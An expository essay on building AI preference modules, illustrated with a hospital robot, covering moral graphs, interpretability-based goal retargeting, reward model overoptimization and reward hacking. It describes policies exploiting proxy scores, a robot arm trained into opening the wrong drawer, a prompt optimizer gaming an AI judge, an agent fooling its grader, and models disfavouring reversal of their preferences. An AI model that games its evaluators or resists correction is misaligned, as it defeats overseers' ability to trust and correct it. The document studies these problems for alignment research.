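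Developers of language models use comparisons because they can't write a formula for a helpful answer. Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision problem that lacks only a reward. The state is the text so far, an action adds a token, and the result of each action is known. Nothing like the jammed lift can happen while a model only writes text, although it might once the model uses tools.

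The theorem also applies to asking nurses to choose between two videos, because choosing is behaviour. The Bradley-Terry formula is the noisy-rationality formula with two options, so it assumes that nurses usually pick the video they think is better. If tired nurses tend to pick the shorter video, the model will learn that shorter videos are better.

The scores also mix the strength of a preference with the amount of agreement. If all the nurses slightly prefer the lift and choose it every time, the model learns a huge difference. If half strongly prefer the lift and half strongly prefer the corridor, it learns a difference of zero. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A hospital that wants the robot to stay put when it should therefore has to include staying put among the options that nurses compare. Even a model that predicts comparisons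 well can be overoptimized.

### The moral graph

A comparison records what someone chose, but not why. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect the reasons and store them in a form people could read.

The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer.

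Many people first answer with a slogan, so GPT-4 asked participants about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to when making them. It turned their answers into a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to attend to, and participants could edit the card. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

To connect the cards, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. If most thought so, an arrow joined the two cards, labelled with the context in which it applied. PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, found the leading values by following chains of arrows. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. The median participant took 15 minutes.

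About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The process also scored higher on measures of legitimacy than voting on written principles. Women who had considered an abortion expressed the value "Informed Autonomy" most often. As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph can be used to find expertise without anyone choosing the experts. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one value.

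They also tested whether the values apply beyond the question that prompted them. Participants endorsed 38.2% of the cards that came from their own question and 38.3% of those from the other two. These similar rates could mean that the values generalize well, or that the cards are vague enough to suit almost anything.

The agreement about wisdom is harder to interpret because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have responded partly to the writing. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the result. A good control would be to have GPT-4 write equally persuasive stories with the values in the opposite order.

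All three researchers later worked with a larger group on *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which extends the project from AI models to institutions and calls for "thick models of value". The 2024 study shows that Americans can produce such a graph and mostly like it. It doesn't show whether a model trained on the graph behaves better, because it had no results from such a model.

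As a module, the graph has a clear advantage over a reward model because a hospital could read it, remove a card and see who had endorsed the rest. But the robot's planner could not use it directly. An arrow might show that protecting a patient's privacy is wiser than saving time when the patient is being wheeled back from surgery, but not how many minutes of delay that privacy justifies. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest having people or a language model rate how well each response follows the leading value, then training on the ratings. This brings back a learned score, but with a readable record of the values it should reflect.

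## Finding human values inside a trained model

Klingefjord and colleagues interviewed 500 people to build their graph of values. A large language model has been trained on far more text about what people want than those interviews produced, and a hospital robot that predicts patients' movements well has probably learned what makes them flinch. Some researchers would therefore look for human values inside a trained network instead of gathering more judgements. They would find the right concept and make it the planner's goal, so nobody would have to write a cost module like LeCun's by hand.

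### Retargeting the search

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth set out the idea in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). (Interpretability is the study of what a network computes internally.) He assumes the network contains a concept that matches what its developers want, such as human values or the user's intention. He also assumes it contains a general-purpose search, a process that can take any goal and look for a plan to achieve it. Some researchers worry about this kind of inner optimizer. Wentworth wants to change the search's goal in three steps.

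1. Find the network's internal representation of the target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that the target becomes its goal.

Suppose one network runs the hospital robot, and training on delivery times has made its search optimize for speed. Engineers could find the pattern of activity that represents patients being comfortable and having their medicines, and connect the search to that pattern instead. The robot would keep everything it has learned about lifts and trolleys. This works only if training has already separated the goal, the search and the knowledge through emergent modularity.

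Wentworth argues that his method would eliminate the inner alignment problem, which is how to make a trained system pursue the goal its developers intended rather than another goal that happened to do well in training. Developers would still have to choose the target goal. He expects that they would have to express it in terms of the network's internal concepts, and repeat the method throughout training so that the system did not become misaligned before they applied it. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values". He also doubts that the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. The method was still his plan three years later, in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025).

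### Giving a concept a high value

Byrnes, LeCun's critic, has a similar plan for agents that have a value function by design. He thinks that one part of the brain produces thoughts and another gives each thought a value. If someone you greatly admire convinced you that the moon is wonderful, you might gaze at it more, collect moon-themed cards and oppose anyone who wanted to blow it up. People value concepts in this way all the time, even though it makes little sense to call the moon good, since it is neither an action nor an outcome.

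To do the same to a machine, engineers would first train it until it had learned the concept of human flourishing, which it would need to understand people who talk about flourishing. They would record which internal activity appears when someone in a video says "human flourishing", then check that this activity represents flourishing itself and not people saying the words. They would then edit the value function to give the concept a very high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.

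In Byrnes's simplified model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it:

V(thought) = w<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + …

Suppose engineers give the hospital robot's concept "patients at ease" a value of 10 and every other concept a value of 0. If "patients at ease" has a weight of 0.5 in the thought of waiting for a patient to pass and 0.1 in the thought of squeezing by, waiting scores 5 and squeezing by scores 1, so the robot waits.

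But recharging scores 0, so a robot that did not plan far ahead would let its battery run flat. Byrnes suggests letting useful steps gradually acquire some value from the flourishing they lead to. The robot might then come to want charge for its own sake, which is close to what he feared from LeCun's agent. He hopes the robot would still value the original concept much more than these steps, but admits he doesn't know whether it would.

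| | Retargeting the search | Byrnes's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Training has produced one that accepts any goal | Engineers build the planner and value function, so they know where to intervene |
| Concept | The network's concept matches the one people mean | The same, and it must still match after further learning |
| Tools | Good enough to find and rewire both the concept and the search | Good enough to find the concept and confirm what it stands for |
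| Timing | Repeated during training | After the agent learns the concept and before it can resist |

Byrnes chose flourishing over helpfulness partly because it is easier to find inside a trained model. Engineers can find the activity for flourishing by showing the machine films of other people flourishing. To find the activity for "I am being sincerely helpful", they would have to observe the machine when it is sincerely helpful, but they can't distinguish this from pretending by looking at its behavior.

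He has since become more worried about what happens after the edit. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he writes that the plan has severe issues that may not be solvable, and that it conflicts with continuous learning. An agent that keeps learning will meet cases its old concept did not cover and will have to extend the concept, and nothing in the plan controls how it does so. If the robot learned "patients at ease" on an ordinary ward, it might later decide that the most heavily sedated patients are the most at ease.

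### Why the concept might be there

Both plans need the machine's concepts to resemble human ones. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that they will, because the structure of the world makes some ways of summarizing it more useful than others. Wentworth's standard example is a box of gas. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time an observer can predict nothing from the details. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box remain useful. This is true for a person, an alien or a superintelligence, so all of them have reason to use the concept of temperature.

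Wentworth has tried to formalize this mathematically as what he calls natural latents. Roughly, a summary of a system is natural if you can work it out from many separate parts of the system and if, once you know it, knowing one part doesn't help you predict the others. The temperature of a room in Simon's insulated building is close to natural in this sense, since you can read it from any cubicle's thermometer. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, the theory explains a lot about which information is worth keeping but much less about how a mind would represent it. Finding a concept in a network requires knowing how networks encode such summaries, and Wentworth calls the study of that question "much more wide open".

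Thane Ruthenis, another AI safety researcher, argues that the world model will also be a distinct part of an advanced network. His post *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* uses the example of a customer ordering a sculpture from an artist. They can only do business if each message always means the same thing. If sculptures differ in the number of figures and the expression on each face, the messages will probably develop a slot for each of these. Ruthenis expects specialized parts of a network to develop stable formats for communicating with each other for the same reason.

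In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), Ruthenis expects a trained network to keep its world model in one consistent format. An AI that plays chess and also argues with people could keep two separate stores of knowledge. But if it argues with its chess opponent during the game, an insult may affect the next move, so it needs to combine them. A planner can't know in advance which facts will matter, so it needs access to all of them in a common format. Engineers who worked out that format could read the whole world model at once. They could then discard the rest of the network and train a new planner on the world model, with a goal defined in terms of the concepts they found there. Ruthenis does not expect the same consistency in the network's habits and goals, which each need consistent inputs and outputs but can work in any way internally.

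Ruthenis also reports evidence against his view. Researchers used an editing method called ROME to change a language model's belief about where the Eiffel Tower is. When asked about the tower, the edited model answered as if it were in Rome, but when asked about Rome, it didn't mention the tower. Similarly, edits to facts about cheese did not carry over to particular kinds of cheese. A model that kept its facts about Rome in one place would probably not behave this way. Ruthenis suspects that researchers have not yet found the unified world model, and also that the models of the time were not capable enough to need one. Either could be true, but together they could explain away almost any negative result. Repeating the experiment on much more capable models would be a fairer test.

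A commenter on his interfaces post, who had spent five years reading the code of the MySQL database, doubted that working systems need clear boundaries. One function in that code is over 1,500 lines long, uses hundreds of variables and runs in almost every query. Programmers had optimized it for twenty years, making the easiest available change each time. Another reader replied that the function's comments divide it into five phases, and that its conditions combine only about four to eight terms. The reply is fair, but programmers wrote those comments, and a trained network has none.

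By September 2025, Ruthenis had switched from looking for a readable world model to trying to build one. *Research Agenda* proposes compressing a large, varied dataset into the shortest description in a language that people can read, such as Python, with no agent attached. He reasons that the shortest description would have to use the world's natural structure. Neural networks may contain similar structure, but nobody knows how to decode it. He thinks the work could take three to five years, though he had barely begun one of its three main parts.

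### Values inside a person's picture of the world

Even a perfectly readable world model might not contain the right thing to aim at. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth points out that people care about latent variables, which are things they infer but cannot observe directly. A parent wants a child to be happy, not just to look happy. People also care about strangers they will never meet, so neither their observations nor their choices fully reveal what they value.

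Wentworth models a person as choosing the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)], where X stands for the latent variables in the person's own world model. Some of those variables may correspond to nothing real. Suppose a patient asks the robot to stay out of a side room to avoid disturbing her late husband's ghost. The robot's world model has no variable for the ghost. If the robot adopts her world model, it will make worse predictions. If it aims only to make her believe that the ghost is undisturbed, it can go against her request by entering the room while she sleeps.

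Most of what patients want is easier to find in the world than a ghost. Wentworth thinks many human concepts, such as trees, correspond to patterns in the world that a very different mind could also recognize. These natural abstractions would solve the pointers problem for such concepts. A commenter on his 2025 update replied that concepts such as love and humour depend on having a human kind of mind, so an AI may not find them natural. This seems less worrying for a network trained on human writing, since it can hardly predict a joke without some concept of humour. But the commenter also argued that how people would revise their values after reflection depends on how human minds work, and a network could know what people find funny now without being able to revise that concept as they would.

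Charlie Steiner began work on value learning hoping for a separate object, like a utility function, that engineers could plug into any planner. In *The AI is the model* (2019), he explains why he gave up that hope. If he wants to go to the gym, an AI that models the world as atoms has to represent "Charlie", "go" and "gym" before it can represent what he wants. Each human concept depends on others, so the AI ends up modelling the person's whole inner world.

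Steiner allows that an AI might in principle convert all this into a score for every possible history of the universe. (It has to score whole histories because people care about how things change and how long they last.) But the full set of scores would be far too large to build or use. A compressed version would have to constantly refer to the AI's concepts, so the planner would need to keep consulting the model of people, and end-to-end training would make the two grow together "like two trees growing intertwined". Steiner concludes that the usable account of human values is more or less the entire AI.

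This is a serious objection to a preference model that a hospital could remove from one robot and install in another. The objection is weaker against retargeting, because the concept stays in the network that gives it meaning and only the search's connection to it changes. But nobody can then specify, test or replace the concept without the rest of that network. For a narrow job, a few features such as distance, noise and waiting time may stand in for the patient's inner world well enough.

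Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, thinks that the method for aiming an AI can't always be cleanly separated from the choice of what to aim it at. Researchers often assume that they can develop the method first and choose the target later, but Millidge thinks that knowing what values are could suggest better methods. In his account, which he admits is speculative, values are mostly verbal concepts that people pick up from their culture. These concepts are linked to one another and to feelings of good and bad, and are only loosely tied to drives such as hunger. People hold conflicting values, often don't know what they want, and sometimes change their minds after a conversation.

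If Millidge is right, a language model is a sensible place to look for human values, because it learns from the same words people do. But a search over plans needs a way to rank them, and values made up of conflicting associations may not give a single ranking. Fixing the goal at one point in time would also leave out the later conversations through which people revise their values.

### If there is no search to retarget

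Wentworth's plan fails if the network has no general search. One commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* thought this was likely, because search takes a lot of computation. A model that can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations cannot compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might consider ten and pick the best, but then most of the intelligence is in the habits that produced those ten. If a robot's habits produce ten fast routes through a crowded ward, changing how it chooses among them will not make it take a quiet route it never considered.

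Wentworth replied that good search methods don't try every option, and that many of their shortcuts work for any goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to a target, ignoring walls, is a useful guide whatever the target is. A general search could generate such shortcuts itself. He also pointed to a colleague who in two years had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad by Christmas and set a website's moderation rules, which suggests that people have a search process they can apply to new tasks. He conceded that most people act from habit most of the time.

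The commenter also asked how one could retarget a search that the system keeps redirecting to smaller problems. Wentworth answered that engineers would change only the outermost goal and let the system set subgoals. The commenter agreed that a network could be built this way, but still expected real systems to depend more on habits tuned to their training.

Someone else cited Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with highly specialized rules for judging who is winning. If engineers told it to keep as many pawns as possible, its search would still run, but those rules and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replied that the general systems that pose most of the danger would not be this specialized. The critic answered that general systems are also much better at some things than others, and that one retargeted at human values might lose to competitors whose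 skills suit their goals.

Language models take on new tasks when someone types them in, so their behaviour is retargetable to some extent, but this doesn't show that they contain a search with one input that an engineer could rewire. Byrnes's plan avoids this problem because engineers would build the planner themselves. Both plans also need very good tools. A method that only detects when the robot is representing a nearby patient would be useful to a monitor, but not good enough for rewiring the robot's goal.

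### What experiments have found

Three different findings can all sound like the discovery of values inside a network.

| What researchers find | How they test for it | In the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of human values | See whether the model can predict what people would choose | It predicts that nurses would object to waking a patient |
| The model's own preferences | Offer it pairs of outcomes and record its choices | It chooses the route that wakes the patient |
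| A direction that changes behaviour | Alter the network's internal activity and watch what it does | It slows down near beds when engineers strengthen the direction |

A direction here is a pattern across many neurons, and it can be stronger or weaker. Retargeting requires the model's knowledge of human values in a form that can serve as a goal.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied models' own preferences. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders, then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) so that

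P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average of 2, y has an average of 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. The largest had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

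Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices. So the information needed to score an outcome is present in these models and easy to extract, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find a preference module there.

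But a probe can extract information that the network never uses to make decisions. It might also be constructing the ranking from general facts about each outcome. A useful control would be to train a second probe to predict the rankings of a particular group of people, such as nurses. If it did equally well, the network would contain enough information to predict many different rankings, and the first probe's success would be weaker evidence that the network stores a ranking of its own.

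A hospital would also not want these preferences. The fitted utilities imply that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference if asked directly. A model can therefore contain information about what people consider acceptable and still make choices that conflict with it. An engineer who used the probe's score as the robot's preference model would mistakenly install the preferences behind those choices instead of that information.

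The study also touches on what models know about human values. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B imitate more than 30 politicians and party averages choosing among 150 policies, and the imitations divided clearly into left and right. Making that distinction requires little knowledge of what a person values. The researchers also propose changing a model's preferences to match those of a citizen assembly, which they simulated using profiles drawn from US census data. They report that this reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios. This method gives the model new preferences without having to find a concept of human values inside it.

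Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, but they caution that this does not show models resisting changes. If the trend continued and began to affect behaviour, engineers would have less time to make Byrnes's edit after a model learns the concept and before it resists the change.

Persona vectors provide the evidence about changing behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models with human judgements, explains how Chen and colleagues extract them from nothing more than a written description of a character trait. The method compares the network's average internal activity when its responses show the trait with the average when they don't. The difference is the vector v:

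v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Engineers can then add αv, a multiple of v, to the network's activity while it runs. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it, without retraining. They can also monitor the model by measuring how strongly the vector is present. Researchers later made ten vectors, one for each end of the five main dimensions psychologists use to describe personality, and found they could combine them.

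This is better evidence of a working part than a probe gives, because changing the activity changes the model's behavior. It also fits Saha, Bergen and Khosla's finding that tasks may separate along directions in a network's activity when they do not separate by neuron. But a persona vector describes the model's character. Strengthening "considerate" might make the robot gentler without giving its planner a score for each corridor or information about whether the patient by the door is frightened.

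None of these experiments uses a network's representation of what people value as a planner's goal. The hospital robot would be a manageable test case. Engineers could look in recordings from adult wards for network activity that predicts how alarmed nurses think a patient is, then check that it still does so on a children's ward. They could artificially strengthen that activity and see whether the robot backs away. Then they could make the planner choose routes that minimize the activity and ask nurses to judge those routes.

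## Optimizing against a preference model

The experiments on values inside networks do not give a planner a goal, but developers of language models have trained against separate preference models for years. These reward models are the closest thing to a preference module in wide use, so experience with them is good evidence of what happens when another part of the system maximizes a learned score.

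### The training loop

The language model is the policy, and each response it writes is an action. A program gives it a prompt, it writes a response, and the reward model scores the response. Training then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, while the reward model's weights stay fixed.

Without a limit, the policy could drift towards any text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, give the usual objective:

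maximize E[r(x, y)] − β D<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>)

E[r(x, y)] is the average score of a response y to a prompt x, π is the policy in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

D<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y))

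The divergence is measured in nats. If the hospital robot at first takes each of four routes a quarter of the time, and training makes it always take the one by the service lift, the divergence is ln 4, or about 1.4 nats.

Some developers replace the human raters with an AI judge or an automatic check, such as running tests on code the policy writes. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that human raters, AI judges and automatic checks all lose information by reducing a complicated objective to a single number. Human raters often approve of long answers, a confident tone and agreement with their own views, so a policy can raise its score by supplying more of these. An automatic check that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with made-up reasoning.

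### A gold model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurement of overoptimization. Asking people to judge a policy at every stage of training would take a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses had actually improved.

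They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n selection leaves the policy alone, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights, as in the training loop. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R, measured from the starting model's average, followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

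The constant a reflects how much real improvement the proxy can deliver, and b reflects how strongly further optimization undermines that improvement. Both constants differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which determines how many responses each value of d requires. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25.

| d | KL divergence | Responses to choose from | True reward |
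|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 nat | About 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 nats | About 150 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 nats | About 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 nats | About 24 million | 0 |

True reward peaks when the proxy picks the best of about 150 responses. When it picks from 24 million, the chosen response is no better on average than the model's first response. The proxy score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watches only the proxy would see steady progress. For any values of the constants, the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the d of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 2.7 times.

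Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimization. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not worsen overoptimization, though the researchers tried only two sizes.

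Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose each proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, with both following normal curves of equal width. On average, a response that scores 2 points above the mean is then only 1 point better than the mean, but a higher score still means a better response.

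The experiment uses a gold model in place of a person, so it leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want. The policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas may not hold for policies that can.

### Merging the parts does not help

Some training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimize, even though they have no separate score for the policy to exploit. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fits them as well, with GPT-4's judgments used as a proxy for true quality. Overoptimization is therefore not specific to modular designs.

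Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, makes an economic case for keeping preferences separate from predictions. Suppose the hospital assigns a penalty of 1 to a needless stop and 200 to touching a patient. A robot with accurate probabilities should stop whenever the chance of contact exceeds 1/(1 + 200), or about 0.5%. If the hospital later decides that contact is twice as bad, the threshold drops to about 0.25% without any retraining. A predictor trained with the original penalties may not distinguish a 0.3% risk from a 0.4% one, and changing the threshold cannot recover the difference.

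Gans proves that separating predictions from preferences is at least as good for any decision as building the preferences in, provided that building them in makes extra information less valuable during training and that users apply the right threshold. Building them in can work better when people find probabilities hard to use. Separation protects the predictions but not the choice. Best-of-n, which also applies the preference model after training, overoptimizes too.

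### How much optimization the data can support

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how far a developer can safely optimize with a given number of comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence in nats.

They derive this from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal curve with standard deviation σ. The gain over the starting policy can then be at most

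σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N draws from a normal curve is typically about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average. A budget of K nats lets the policy choose from roughly e<sup>K</sup> responses, while M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The smaller number limits the gain.

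To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a gold model with 70 billion weights label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, but the square root fit better for the larger proxies.

The safety margin therefore grows very slowly with more data. If the gain is proportional to √ln M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the divergence K in step with ln(pM), so doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra divergence. A hospital with 3,000 relevant comparisons from its nurses would get a budget of around 8 nats. This is only a rough guide, because the experiments used no human labels and did not train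 a policy by reinforcement learning.

### Which errors matter

A proxy can score every output incorrectly and still do no harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy still ranks outputs correctly, so optimizing against it never causes true quality to decline. Wahi explains that, depending on the proxy, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and later recover.

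The training objective shows what decides between these. The policy that maximizes it multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential of its score, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π(y) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(y) e<sup>r(y)/β</sup>

Let t = 1/β be the strength of optimization, and write the score as r = R + ε, where R is the true reward and ε is the proxy's error. Differentiating the average true reward with respect to t gives

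dE[R]/dt = Cov(R, r) = Var(R) + Cov(R, ε)

The covariance Cov(R, ε) is positive if the error ε tends to be higher for better responses, and negative if it tends to be higher for worse ones. If the error is constant or independent noise, the covariance is zero and true reward never falls. True reward falls only when the proxy overrates bad responses so much that the covariance is below −Var(R), where Var(R) is the variance of the true reward.

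These quantities all describe the responses the policy gives at strength t, so they change as t rises. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses measures the covariance at the start. Later, the policy may have stopped giving most of the obviously bad responses, and the responses it still gives may score well either because they are good or because the proxy is wrong about them.

The score can also rise without real improvement. Wahi describes a company's automated system that revised a prompt to raise its score from an AI judge. One revision adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, which raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but precision at identifying defects did not improve.

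### Opening the wrong drawer

The same mathematics applies to a type of behaviour. As optimization begins, a behaviour becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average score of everything it competes with. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A reward model called Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight camera frames and the instruction. The researchers trained the arm in simulation, some copies on this score and others on the simulator's own record of how far the correct drawer had opened, then tried all of them on a real arm.

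| Training signal | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Simulator's record | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Repaired Robometer | 31% | 16% | 18% | 11% |

Training on Robometer raised the arm's success rate, but the arm also opened the wrong drawer far more often, three times as often on the real arm. Before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing, when the failure was a wrong drawer. This weakness was hidden in the overall figure because most failures made little progress and were easy to spot.

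The average scores explain the result. Before training, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, and all attempts 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt gets the average score for its type and β is 0.5, the exponential formula predicts that successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%, both at the expense of the remaining failures. Wrong-drawer attempts can therefore become more common even though Robometer scores them slightly below successes, because it scores them well above the other failures.

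Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that developers can run before training. They let the untrained robot make a few hundred attempts, sort the failures by type, and compare each type's average score with that of the attempts it competes with. In a second task, where the arm had to stack a particular cube, the check flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The check was correct in all nine studies, and in seven the researchers made the prediction before training.

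A hospital could copy this with little effort. Leaving medicine at the wrong bed probably looks a lot like success on camera, so nurses could sort a few hundred simulated deliveries and see how the reward model scores the wrong-bed ones. The check covers only failures that the robot already commits and that someone thought to label, so it would miss any new ones that training can produce.

The repair in the table's last row changes the score. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the images again, and uses Robometer to rescore the attempt. Opening the wrong drawer then scores 0.19 on average, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts, so training no longer favours it. This worked very well, but it needs a simulator and a designer who already knows what sort of mistake to remove.

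### Turner's argument

In all these experiments, the optimizer was a training program or a selection rule that had no information about the reward model's weaknesses. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the problem becomes much worse when a capable agent takes the score as its goal. Byrnes raised a similar objection to LeCun's planner, but Turner concluded that developers should stop designing agents with that goal.

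His example is a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first, they behave alike. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices that irrelevant things raise her ratings, such as spending time near a teacher she likes, and he does more of them. If he became superintelligent, he might find a way to talk her into any rating. He has no reason to avoid this, because he cares about getting a high rating even if it is mistaken.

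A separate grader gives the planner an incentive to fool it, so the two parts work against each other. Turner argues that checking a plan is no easier than inventing one when the planner knows how the grader works and designs plans to get past it, though checking may usually be easier. He estimated a chance of about 95% that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent planner, and about 90% even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

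Turner's argument applies more strongly to a robot whose planner searches for the highest output of a preference module than to a chatbot trained with the help of a reward model. He does not object to using scores as a training signal, since a policy rewarded for good deliveries may learn to pursue deliveries without ever considering scores. He also does not object to considering three plans and picking the one that seems best.

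The main reply is that the alternative has the same weakness. Suppose developers want an agent that cares about diamonds, but during training they reward it for showing them a picture of diamonds that they mistake for real ones. The agent may learn to care about pictures, and a capable agent will pursue pictures just as hard. Preventing this also requires good evaluation. The critic who made this point added that an imperfect grader is enough if its particular planner can't fool it. The grader could examine the reasoning behind each plan and reject any plan that would make the planner smarter without improving the grader.

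Turner answers that an agent that wants diamonds will try not to be mistaken about diamonds, while one that wants high grades will welcome the mistake. The difference is real, but it protects only against errors the agent would recognize. The critic imagines an agent that finds a cheaper process that leaves slight impurities and must decide whether the product still counts as diamond. If the agent's idea of a diamond differs from its designers', it won't see an error to correct.

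Turner seems to be right that a powerful planner should not have a learned score as its only target, but he has not shown that developers can give an agent the right values without a reliable grader somewhere in training. The argument matters less for the hospital robot. Turner expects little trouble when an agent has only a few actions to choose from, and a robot choosing among a few dozen routes has few opportunities to fool anyone.

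### What the remedies cost

Limiting the KL divergence is the easiest remedy, and the training objective already includes a penalty for it. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy from going as far past the peak, but true reward at any given divergence was no higher than without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. Developers give up some improvement and still have to find out where the peak is. They also can't infer much about the right limit for reinforcement learning from one that suits best-of-n, because reinforcement learning uses far more divergence for the same improvement.

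A serious change in behavior can also produce only a small divergence. Suppose a robot leaves medicine at the wrong bed on 1% of its rounds, and training raises this to 10% but changes nothing else. The divergence is 0.1 ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.9 ln(0.90/0.99), or about 0.14 nats, well within any budget discussed here. In the drawer experiments, wrong-drawer failures increased with divergence at every checkpoint, so gentler optimization would only have slowed the increase.

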